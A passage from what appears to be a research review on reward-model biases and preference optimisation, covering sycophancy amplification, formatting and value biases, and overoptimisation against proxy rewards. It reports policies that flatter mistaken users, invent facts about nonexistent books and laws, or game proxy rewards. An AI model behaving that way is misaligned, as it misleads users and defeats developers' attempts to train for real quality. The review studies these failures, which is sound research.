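By the same calculation, unrelated choices at the observed rates would produce disagreement on 49% of jargon pairs. The actual figure was over 50%, so the reward models predicted people's choices on jargon no better than chance. Skew alone doesn't show how often reward models and people disagree. On sycophancy, the reward models picked the more agreeable version slightly less often than people did, yet the two disagreed on about 41% of pairs, so they must have picked it on different pairs. The AI judges in the study, including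 GPT-4o, favoured sycophantic answers roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise in the human judgments. The researchers' measure of agreement among the three judges counts a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%, so it can't fall below 67%. Agreement was 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy, whereas three people tossing coins would average 75%. The comparison is rough, because judges could also call a tie. Still, the majority verdict on a pair must often have depended on which three people judged it, so even a perfect model of average taste would disagree with many of these verdicts. Agreement was higher on vagueness (85.7%), but those judges were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing.

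The rewriting instructions are another weak point. For jargon, the researchers first asked for technical language suited to experts, then for simple language that non-experts could easily understand. For vagueness, they first asked for a broad overview, then for more depth on the most relevant point. In each case, the second rewrite may improve the answer in ways unrelated to the feature, so the errors from the two rewrites may not cancel.

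### Did the labels teach it?

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the biases in the Skywork preference data, on which all four reward models were trained. They sampled 2,500 pairs of responses. Where only one response in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. Where only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

On the counterfactual pairs, people preferred structure as strongly as the reward models did, so the models' 89.5% preference is not evidence that they exaggerated the 65.5% preference people showed in ordinary pairs. Responses in ordinary pairs also differ in content, which often outweighs format. When the content is the same, there is little besides format to choose by.

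The preference for jargon is more likely to be a learned mistake. The training labels slightly favoured answers with jargon, but people usually rejected it in the counterfactual pairs, where it was the main difference between two answers. Answers with technical terms may often have been better for other reasons, and the reward models may have given the terms some of the credit. However, different people labelled the training data and judged the counterfactual pairs, so the two groups may just have had different tastes. The original annotators would need to judge the counterfactual pairs to settle this.

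The researchers then tried to remove the biases by retraining. They took pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the original label. With at most 1,000 training examples per feature, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. The changes for length, structure and sycophancy were small, and their 95% intervals include zero.

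Structure and sycophancy got slightly worse, if anything, as we should expect from these data. The response with the added feature always loses, so the reward model learns to penalise the feature, whereas a tie would train it to ignore the feature. Learning a penalty helps if the model favours the feature more than people do, but not if it already matches their preferences. Removing one bias may also strengthen another. As with tie training, success wouldn't show where the bias came from.

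### How few biased pairs does it take?

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, had direct control over the labels. They started from UltraFeedback, the dataset of AI ratings, and removed every pair that contained the format they wanted to study. They then added a few pairs in which the two responses were the same except for that format, and labelled the formatted one as chosen. After training a reward model on each mixture, they tested it on 200 similar pairs:

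| Biased pairs added | Model picks the list, after training on list pairs | Model picks bold text, after training on bold pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before the removal, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. About 100 pairs were enough to raise the preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%.

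The experiment's design helps explain why 500 biased pairs had such a large effect. The researchers had deleted every other pair with a list, so the added pairs were the only evidence about lists in the training set, and that evidence was entirely consistent. The responses in each added pair differed only in the list, so no other feature could explain the preference. The test pairs were also made in the same way as the added ones. In ordinary data, where many good answers have lists and many bad ones do too, 500 biased pairs would probably have much less effect.

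The experiment does show that a bias can dominate a reward model without showing up in summary statistics of the labels. Counts from existing datasets are consistent with this. In a collection of 700,000 preference pairs, bold text appeared in 2.4% of the preferred responses and 1.7% of the others. A reward model trained on that collection picked the bold version of otherwise identical responses 95.5% of the time. Emojis were slightly rarer in the preferred responses (0.49% compared with 0.61%), and the model picked the version with emojis only 15% of the time. Both preferences matched the direction of the labels, but their strength had little to do with the size of the difference. How much a policy would exploit such a preference depends on how strongly the developer optimises the policy against the reward model.

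In this experiment the reward model learned what its labels rewarded. A reward model can also have preferences that its labels never taught.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a researcher can test every token in its vocabulary. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama 3 scored about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 scored about 256,000.

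Two reward models from the same developer scored words as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, and the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", even though the question wasn't about those groups. The researchers think this is a side effect of safety training, because such words may appear mostly in rejected responses. Many of the models tested also scored common words higher, some even after allowing for how positive the words were. A base model learns to give common words a high probability, and this may partly carry over into the reward model's scores.

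Christian and colleagues took their human rankings from a website where more than 12,000 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. They had the reward models score the same items and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors, and 0.55 between two reward models. For two items picked at random, a reward model would agree with the visitors about which ranks higher roughly 65% of the time, and with another reward model about 78% of the time.

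The reward models seem to share some departures from human opinion. "Universe" ranked first among the visitors but 320th on average among the models. However, the visitors saw pictures, answered a differently worded question and were not a representative group. They were also not the annotators the reward models had learned from.

### The same labels on different language models

The contrast between love and freedom could have been peculiar to two models, so Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* with dictionaries that psychologists use to classify words. "Agency" words concern individual goals, such as success and ability, and "communion" words concern relationships, such as family and friendship. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

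Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did as answers to the positive questions, and ranked communion words lower. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words in a Gemma-based model, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words in a Llama-based model. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. If the familiarity of the words alone explained the pattern, Llama-based models would have ranked agency words higher for both questions. The pattern did not reverse for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, so familiarity could still explain those results.

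The language models underneath had the same split. Llama 3.2 3B gave relatively higher probability to agency words and Gemma 2 2B to communion words, both in the instruction-tuned versions and in the base models. To compare whole vocabularies, the researchers adapted the idea of an implicit reward and treated Llama as if it were a preference-tuned version of Gemma. For a token with probability p under Gemma and q under Llama, they calculated

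score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

The weight ½(p + q) keeps junk tokens that neither model would write from dominating the result. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

The published reward models were trained differently, so their labels could still have produced the difference. To test this, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. When trained on about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the two models differed most at the start. The gap narrowed during roughly the first third of training, then stopped narrowing, and the finished models still differed. Because the labels were the same, the gap must have come from the language models they started from.

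The researchers also varied the amount of data, using between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset. The gap shrank as they added pairs, and they estimate that closing it takes about 100,000, though this is a rough figure from a handful of training runs. They also trained only a small set of added weights, and full training might override the starting point sooner. Still, the trend suggests that inherited errors often persist because there is too little data to correct them. The reward model starts with the language model's preferences and keeps them until enough labels contradict them. Few annotators ever have to choose between love and freedom, so an inherited preference between the two may last a long time.

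The 100,000 figure has exceptions. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the Llama-based model did not narrow during training on the Skywork pairs, and a gap remained even after training on 106,000 pairs from the other dataset. Two reward models from another team, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, also differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training included an extra term that preserves the underlying model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the model's values as well. This is a guess, because Christian and colleagues did not train models with and without that term.

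Two models can converge on the same errors, especially if they learn them from the same biased labels, so a closed gap would not show that the reward models had become accurate. Cross-tuning has a similar limitation, because it shows how much the starting point matters but not which starting point is better.

### What one-word answers leave open

Reward models learn mostly from full responses, so scoring a single word is an unusual task for them. In the 2025 study, whether an answer was grammatical seemed to have little effect on the models' scores, and the model built on Gemma scored "miraculous" above "miracle". A policy would rarely give an ungrammatical answer, because the reference model gives it very little probability, so high scores for such answers have little practical effect.

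That study also searched for longer answers with very high or low scores by repeatedly swapping tokens. The results resembled those for single words in some ways, but many of the highest-scoring strings were close to gibberish. These strings are better evidence of where the reward model fails than of what advice a policy trained on it would give.

The question of what is the greatest thing ever also has no correct answer. If a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model rank the words differently, they can't both match the annotators, but the experiment doesn't show which is further from them. The preference might also disappear in longer answers, where the reward model has much more content to score.

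Researchers could test this with counterfactual pairs. They could write two versions of the same career advice, one stressing independence and the other family, and score both with each reward model. If the Llama-based model scored the independence version higher and the Gemma-based model scored the family version higher, the inherited preference would extend to the kind of text that policies write. The original annotators could then judge the same pairs, which would show which model's preferences differ more from theirs.

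## How does optimisation enlarge a small bias in the reward?

If the reward even slightly favours agreeing with mistaken users, a policy can agree with them far more often than annotators preferred agreement. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with formatting. A few biased pairs taught a reward model formatting preferences, which policies trained with PPO or repeated rounds of DPO easily exploited. Shapira and colleagues worked out how much any behaviour changes when a developer optimises against a given reward.

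### The change in a behaviour as a covariance

Let g(x, y) measure some behaviour in response y to prompt x. For sycophantic agreement, g is 1 if the response endorses the user's false claim and 0 if it corrects it. The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies each response's reference probability by the weight w = exp(r(x, y)/β) and divides it by Z, the average weight over the reference model's responses. The tuned policy's average of g is therefore

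E_π[g] = E_ref[g · w] / Z

Now subtract the reference model's average. Since Z = E_ref[w], both terms fit over the same denominator:

E_π[g] − E_ref[g] = (E_ref[g · w] − E_ref[g] · E_ref[w]) / Z = Cov_ref(g, w) / Z

The last step is the definition of covariance. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with the weight among the reference model's responses. The right-hand side does not depend on the tuned policy, so a researcher can estimate the change before training anything.

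The formula is simpler for behaviours that are either present or absent. Let p be the share of the reference model's responses that agree, m₁ the average weight of those responses, and m₀ the average weight of the ones that correct the user. Then

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Equivalently, optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀.

When the pressure is weak, r/β is small and w is close to 1 + r/β. The change is then approximately

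(1/β) · p(1 − p) · (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

The difference in the last bracket is the mean reward gap. When optimisation is weak enough, the sign of this gap determines whether agreement on that prompt rises or falls. The change in the model's overall sycophancy is the average of these changes over prompts.

### From a 60% preference to 94% agreement

Suppose annotators choose an agreeing response over a correcting one 60% of the time. The log-odds of that choice are ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405, so a Bradley-Terry reward model scores the agreeing response 0.405 higher. For simplicity, assume the score depends only on whether a response agrees or corrects.

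If the reference model agrees 20% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 0.25. At 1/β = 1, an agreeing response has 1.5 times the weight of a correcting one, which raises the odds to 0.375 and the rate to 27%. Each further unit of 1/β multiplies the odds by 1.5 again. The table also shows models that agree much less often at the start.

| 1/β | Odds multiplied by | Starting at 20% | Starting at 1% | Starting at 0.1% |
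|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 65% | 7% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 58 | 94% | 37% | 5.5% |

In every row, annotators prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons. But the policy is trained to get a high score, and here agreement always scores higher.

When a model is confident in its answer, optimisation at first barely changes how often it agrees. The initial change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of agreeing, and this is 0.16 when the model agrees 20% of the time but only 0.001 when it agrees 0.1% of the time. Shapira and colleagues conclude that confidence effectively eliminates the amplification, which is right for moderate pressure but not for strong pressure, because the odds of agreeing still grow by the same factor however confident the model was. At 1/β = 10, a model that used to agree 1% of the time does so more than a third of the time.

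The 60% is roughly realistic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far responses in three preference datasets went along with the user. When one response was more agreeable than the other, people preferred it about 59% of the time in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, but only 52.5% of the time in Community Alignment. Even a 52.5% preference would take the first model from 20% to about 40% at 1/β = 10. But these figures include replies to users who were right, so they are only a rough guide to how people judge replies to false claims.

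Real training also falls short of the exact solution. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on pairs labelled by one reward model and measured the improvement with another. At the same KL divergence from the reference model, the DPO policy achieved about half the gain that exact reweighting would produce. The percentages in the table are therefore better read as the exact solution for the reward than as forecasts of training results.

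The weak-pressure formula is less accurate still. For the model that starts at 20%, it predicts 26%, 52% and 85%, so it gets the direction right but underestimates the rise. Choi and colleagues used a similar first-order formula to predict how human ratings change when selection favours high-scoring items. Adding a second-order term cut the prediction error by 6% to 34%, depending on the dataset. They checked the predictions only up to a KL divergence of 0.10, which even best-of-2 usually exceeds.

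### Which comparisons create the gap?

The mean reward gap depends on mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Shapira and colleagues summarise the annotators' bias on a prompt as

B = average over mixed pairs of log(P(agreeing wins) / P(correcting wins))

where both responses come from the reference model. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the log-odds for each pair equal the difference between the two scores. With unlimited data, B is then exactly the mean reward gap. A developer could therefore estimate the gap from people's votes without fitting a reward model, although each pair would need many votes, because a single vote says almost nothing about the odds.

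Weak optimisation can reduce agreement even when agreeing responses win most of their comparisons. Suppose that 90% of agreeing responses win 60% of their comparisons, while the other 10% endorse something so dangerous that they win only 1%. Agreement still wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds of winning are −4.6 for the dangerous responses, which brings the average across agreeing responses down to −0.09, so weak optimisation would reduce agreement.

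The change in agreement is negative only under very weak optimisation, where 1/β is below about 0.1. Above that it is positive, and at 1/β = 5 a model that started out agreeing 20% of the time agrees 63% of the time. The policy drops the dangerous responses and keeps the agreeing ones that people like. A developer who relied on B alone would have predicted the wrong direction at almost any useful level of optimisation.

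B can also mislead when no set of scores fits people's preferences. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four responses in which B is +0.32 but the best-fitting reward model has a mean gap of −0.07. They also prove that the mean gap is positive if B is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs.

### When rare responses reverse the direction

As optimisation gets stronger, its result depends less on average scores and more on the highest ones. Suppose that a reward model scores corrections 0.405 above ordinary agreeing responses, but scores one agreeing response in a hundred 3 above them, perhaps because it is unusually warm and well written. A gap of 3 is plausible, since it means beating an ordinary agreeing response 95% of the time. Corrections still score clearly higher on average. If the reference model agrees 20% of the time, the rate of agreement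 falls to 17% at 1/β = 1, but rises to 36% at 1/β = 2 and to more than 99% at 1/β = 5.

In the opposite example, from Shapira and colleagues' paper, the rare high scores belong to corrections, so agreement rises under weak optimisation pressure and falls under strong pressure. In both cases, a test at one value of β doesn't show what happens at another.

The rare high-scoring responses may deserve their scores, or the reward model may have overrated them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model, even with a KL penalty. The reward models examined in the paper seemed to have light-tailed errors, for which the penalty does prevent this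 failure.

### Testing a reward without training a policy

Best-of-N offers a way to see what a reward favours while leaving the language model's weights alone. Let U(y) be the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than y. For y to win, the other N − 1 draws must all score lower, which has probability U(y)^(N−1) if there are no ties. Any of the N draws could be the winner, so best-of-N multiplies each response's probability by N · U(y)^(N−1). By the same steps as before,

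change in g = N · Cov_ref(g, U^(N−1))

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the responses, so a response that scores far above the rest gains no more than one that scores slightly above them. This makes it less sensitive than RLHF to a few extreme scores.

How much best-of-N enlarges a bias depends heavily on how far the scores of agreeing and correcting responses overlap. If every agreeing response outscored every correcting one, best-of-2 would raise agreement from 20% to 36%. If the agreeing response won in only 60% of mixed pairs, agreement would rise to just 23%. Best-of-N also stays close to the reference model, with a KL divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for N = 16 and 4.5 for N = 256. Reinforcement learning can move much further from it.

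### Do reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. In their prompts, the user pressured the model on a factual question by either suggesting an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or challenging the model's previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and compared the average scores.

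On roughly 30–40% of prompts, responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The models therefore usually favoured correcting the user, whereas random scoring would favour agreement on about half the prompts. Whether optimisation makes a policy more sycophantic overall depends on the size of the score gaps in each direction and on how unsure the policy is about each question.

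The responses were also generated with two different system prompts. One told the model to support the user's stance and never admit that it could be wrong, and the other told it to put accuracy first. The two sets may therefore differ in warmth, confidence and length as well as in agreement, and the researchers did not control for this. They acknowledge that the gap may partly reflect a preference for an encouraging style. Not every prompt contained a false claim to correct. In one example they show, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

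Next, they split the prompts by whether the gap favoured agreement or correction, and applied best-of-N to ordinary responses from a different model. As N increased, agreement rose on the first group of prompts and fell on the second, as predicted. The covariance formula is a theorem and didn't need testing, but the experiment showed that a gap measured on made-to-order responses from one model predicted what happened to another model's ordinary responses.

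The evidence from a trained policy is much weaker. Shapira and colleagues compared one SFT model with one PPO checkpoint trained from it, and found that the PPO checkpoint was more sycophantic. They used existing models, so they could not vary β or change the reward while keeping everything else the same. The result is consistent with their explanation, but equally so with many others.

The similar results for the three reward models may not generalise either. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model got right when the user expressed no view, and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer the user suggested. On questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, the rate ranged from 22% to 55% across five reward models. One of those models switched on 12% of questions in one dataset and 51% in another.

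### Annotators who judge replies to their own prompts

Annotators may prefer a response that agrees with a mistaken user because they like its supportive tone or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest under "author-coupled" labelling, in which the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because that person is especially likely to hold the mistaken belief. The thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training were author-coupled.

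Nobody has tested the conjecture, and the figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer only a hint. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own prompts, the more agreeable reply to a false moral or interpersonal claim won more often than it lost, by 23 percentage points. The margin was 3 points in hh-rlhf, whose crowdworkers judged as if they had written the requests, and −2 in Community Alignment. Across all claims, however, the margin was slightly larger in hh-rlhf than in Chatbot Arena. The datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and instructions, and any of these could explain the pattern.

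A proper test would show the same pairs to the prompt's author and to other people, some of whom share the author's mistaken belief. If those who share the belief favour agreement as much as the author does, the belief is probably responsible. If the author favours it more, being the person agreed with probably matters too.

### Making the truth known with a gold reward

When a heavily optimised policy performs badly, we want to know how much of the damage comes from errors in the reward and how much from optimisation pressure. To find out, we need to know the true quality of every response at every level of pressure, and human annotators are too expensive for this.

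Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of human annotators. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the resulting responses with both the gold model and the proxy. The gold score is correct by definition, so any disagreement between the two is the proxy's error.

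As optimisation pressure increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. Under best-of-N, the gold score closely followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Larger proxies and more labels led to better gold scores.

Random error alone would not make the gold score fall. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, the gold score rises by half as much as the proxy's score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those the proxy learned from, where a feature such as length may no longer correlate with quality.

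The pattern also appears in models newer than those of 2022. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training on medical questions with a reward based on a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. On a separate medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept climbing to 72%. The gold score doesn't always fall, however. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and the gold score mostly levelled off. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the rise in the proxy score was not matched by a rise in the gold score. Most of Gao and colleagues' runs had no KL penalty, which may explain the difference.

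Wang and colleagues' results also show how the design separates the effect of reward error from the effect of optimisation pressure. With the pressure fixed at best-of-64, the unsupported share of the proxy's gain was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. Reward error explains these differences, because only the quality of the reward changed. In one reinforcement-learning run, the proxy stayed the same, and increasing pressure raised the unsupported share from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600.

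More labels reduce the error, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory predicts that the best achievable gain grows like

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases √log M by only about a quarter. The prediction fitted well under both best-of-N and exact reweighting, although for the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to log M fitted about equally well. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies or use human preferences.

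### Which habits grow?

Gold scores measure overall quality, so Wang and colleagues ran separate tests for particular habits. They trained policies built on Qwen and Llama against proxies built on each. All the proxies had been trained on the same pool of labels, and none could check facts, but the Qwen proxy rewarded confident detail, while the Llama proxy rewarded signs of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented facts about nonexistent books, laws and towns in 97–100% of tests, up from 83–95% before this training. Those trained against the Llama proxy did so in only 17–30% of tests, but they left 67–98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

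Best-of-N would have missed the formatting habit in the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy. Formatting accounted for 35% of the unsupported gain at the end of training, but its contribution was negative early in training, and there was no sign of it under best-of-N. Reinforcement learning can shift the policy towards responses that were once very rare, while best-of-N can only choose among responses the original model gives.

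Sycophancy did not grow. The gold models scored responses that followed a user's wrong suggestion 0.4 to 1.4 standard deviations below those that didn't, while the proxies scored the two about equally. After training, the rate at which the policies adopted the user's wrong answer was within 9 percentage points of where it started. The mean-gap condition predicts this, because a reward that only fails to penalise agreement does not train the policy to agree more. The rarity of false claims in the training prompts might also explain the lack of change, but questions about nonexistent things were also rare, and the rate of invention still changed a great deal.

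Wang and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy would grow under a reward that favours agreement. The usual gold design cannot test this for human annotators, because it treats the labels as correct. As Gao and colleagues point out, it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. If the gold model shared the annotators' 60% preference for agreement, the rise from 20% to 94% would look like an improvement. An experimenter could instead add a known bonus for agreement when labelling the pairs, and score the trained policies with a gold model that lacks the bonus. Varying the bonus and β separately would show how much of the sycophancy depends on each.

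## What bias does the training objective add by itself?

The trained policy can depart from what people want even if every label is right, the developer chose the compared responses well, and the reward model scores each response exactly as people would. This is because the formula used to train on preferences may favour some responses for reasons unrelated to their quality.

### A 60% preference that becomes 27%

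*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Please suggest a drink" as an example. Suppose that 60% of people prefer tea to coffee, and that the reference model suggests tea 20% of the time. These figures match the earlier example of agreement with mistaken users, so at β = 1 the policy suggests tea only 27% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the shortfall from 60% an algorithmic bias because it arises even when the reward is perfect.

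Their standard is the spread of opinion: an unbiased policy would suggest tea 60% of the time. At β = 1, this happens only if the reference model suggests both drinks equally often. Choosing another β doesn't help in general, because the value that suits one prompt is wrong for the next. In every row of this table, 60% of people prefer tea:

| Reference model suggests tea | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.226 | Policy at β = 0.1 |
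|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 60% | 94% |
| 50% | 60% | 86% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | 96% | 99.6% |

Stopping the training early can reduce the distortion but not remove it, because the policy is moving towards the wrong target.

The distortion is greatest when the reference model gives one response almost all the probability. If it never produces "tea", the policy won't either, however many people prefer tea. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse. To see how often it might occur, they sampled two responses to each of many prompts and compared their probabilities under the reference model. One response usually had nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences between the two were much more even.

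This measurement probably exaggerates the problem. Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one, so the exact wording of a long answer is usually far less probable than that of a short one. Xiao and colleagues themselves suggest this as a likely cause. But an opinion disappears only when the model stops expressing it in any wording, and the probability of one wording is weak evidence of that.

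Their target has a related weakness because it gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r). Suppose people like tea and coffee equally, but there are ten equally good ways to suggest tea and only one to suggest coffee. A policy that meets this target then suggests tea ten times out of eleven.

### Is staying near the reference model a fault?

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near the reference model. It makes errors in the reward harder to exploit and, according to *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026), stabilises the updates. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) shows that, at the optimum, the KL divergence from the reference model is at most the gain in average reward divided by β. If the model's stored knowledge changes only gradually as its outputs change, a policy that stays close to the reference model will keep most of that knowledge.

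With a perfect reward there would be no errors to exploit, so part of this defence would no longer apply. But Xiao and colleagues' experiments show how hard it is to do without a reference model. They replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which encourages the policy to spread its probability over many responses. In theory this gives exactly the proportions they want, but the perplexity of the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual penalty. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, and at 2,344 the text was unreadable. The reward model had learned from real answers, so its scores were unreliable for gibberish, which makes up almost all possible strings of tokens. The effect was much smaller for Llama 2 7B, which had a perplexity of 7.15 compared with 5.48.

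The working version still relies on the reference model to separate sensible responses from nonsense. It applies the entropy bonus only to responses that have at least a certain probability under the reference model, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. This reduced the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's by 29% in Llama 2 and 41% in OPT.

Removing the reference model from a preference loss also introduces a bias. *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (2026) shows that, for actions of equal length, this is equivalent to using a reference model that gives every action the same probability. If a teacher model picks one of two actions 90% of the time and the comparisons favour neither, a loss without a reference model pulls the policy to picking each action half the time.

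Preference tuning adds a bias with or without a KL penalty. The penalty favors the reference model's habits unless the reward outweighs them, while a loss without a reference model discards them. If the reference model names the right capital of Australia 90% of the time, and poorly informed annotators split evenly between the right answer and a wrong one, we should want to keep the model's habit. There is less reason to keep a habit that is only a matter of taste, such as suggesting coffee.

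Xiao and colleagues focused on β = 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) extends the analysis to any β and points out the opposite danger, that a small β gives the majority far more than its share of the answers. Raheja and Pochhi call the limiting case with no penalty "preference collapse", in which the policy always gives the highest-scoring response. An opinion can therefore vanish because β is too small, or because β is too large and the reference model hardly ever expressed it, so a developer who sees only that the opinion has vanished can't tell whether to raise or lower β.

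These formulas also hold only if the code applies the penalty as written. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence can still produce biased gradients, depending on how the code uses it, and that training with biased gradients can become unstable or even collapse. Two developers who use the same β may therefore apply different penalties.

### When the model cannot express the right preferences

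DPO matches RLHF exactly only if the policy can represent any distribution over responses. Real models have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so a change that makes one response more likely also affects others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that if no setting of the parameters reproduces the true rewards, DPO finds the closest implicit rewards the model can express. Each pair of responses counts in proportion to how often annotators compared it, so which rewards are closest depends on the data.

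The smallest example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so each response has a probability of one third. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, and lowering it does the reverse. C's probability always stays between the other two, so the model cannot rank the responses in their true order, B then A then C.

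Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. A's reward is 1 higher than C's, so A wins 73% of them. The DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards of A and C also differ by 1, which requires βθ = 1. With β = 5, θ becomes 0.2, and the policy gives A 40% of the time, C 33% and B 27%. B is the best response but is now the least likely, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to 1.94. This happens even with unlimited accurate labels and a reference model that gives all three responses equally often.

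RLHF with an accurate reward model would move the same parameter in the opposite direction, to about −0.11, and raise the probability of B to 37%. The RLHF objective averages the reward over all the policy's responses, so it doesn't matter that annotators seldom compared B with other responses.

DPO moves θ in the wrong direction here only when the data are quite unbalanced. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the direction is correct. If the two kinds of comparison that involve B are equally common, the direction reverses only when A–C comparisons make up more than about 65% of the data. Pukdee and colleagues found a similar dependence on sampling for circular preferences, which no set of scores can fit. In this example, a correct set of scores exists and a separate reward model could learn it, but the policy cannot represent it.

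Nobody has shown such a reversal in a language model. Gopalan and colleagues offer indirect evidence from AuxDPO, a modified loss that gives every training response an extra adjustable number to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, then used a separate benchmark to test how often it gave the better of two responses the higher score. Accuracy rose by 32% over the starting model with AuxDPO and by 14% with DPO. That fits the theory, but the extra numbers might also have absorbed noise in the labels. The theory is also most accurate when β is large and training barely changes the policy, whereas developers often set β to 0.1 or less.

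A developer could look for the problem by retraining with the same kinds of pairs in different proportions. The proportions shouldn't matter if the policy is flexible enough, the data is plentiful and the preferences are consistent with a set of scores. A habit that appears or reverses when the proportions change suggests that one of these conditions doesn't hold.

### Responses that nobody compared

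An older criticism of DPO is that its loss doesn't stop a policy from giving responses that are missing from the data. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the reference model gives each of two responses half the time and never gives a third. The data contain one comparison, which the first response won. The DPO loss is as low as it can be whenever the second response has zero probability, so a policy that gives the third response 90% of the time and the first 10% achieves the same loss as one that always gives the first. RLHF rules this out because its exact solution never gives a response that the reference model never gives.

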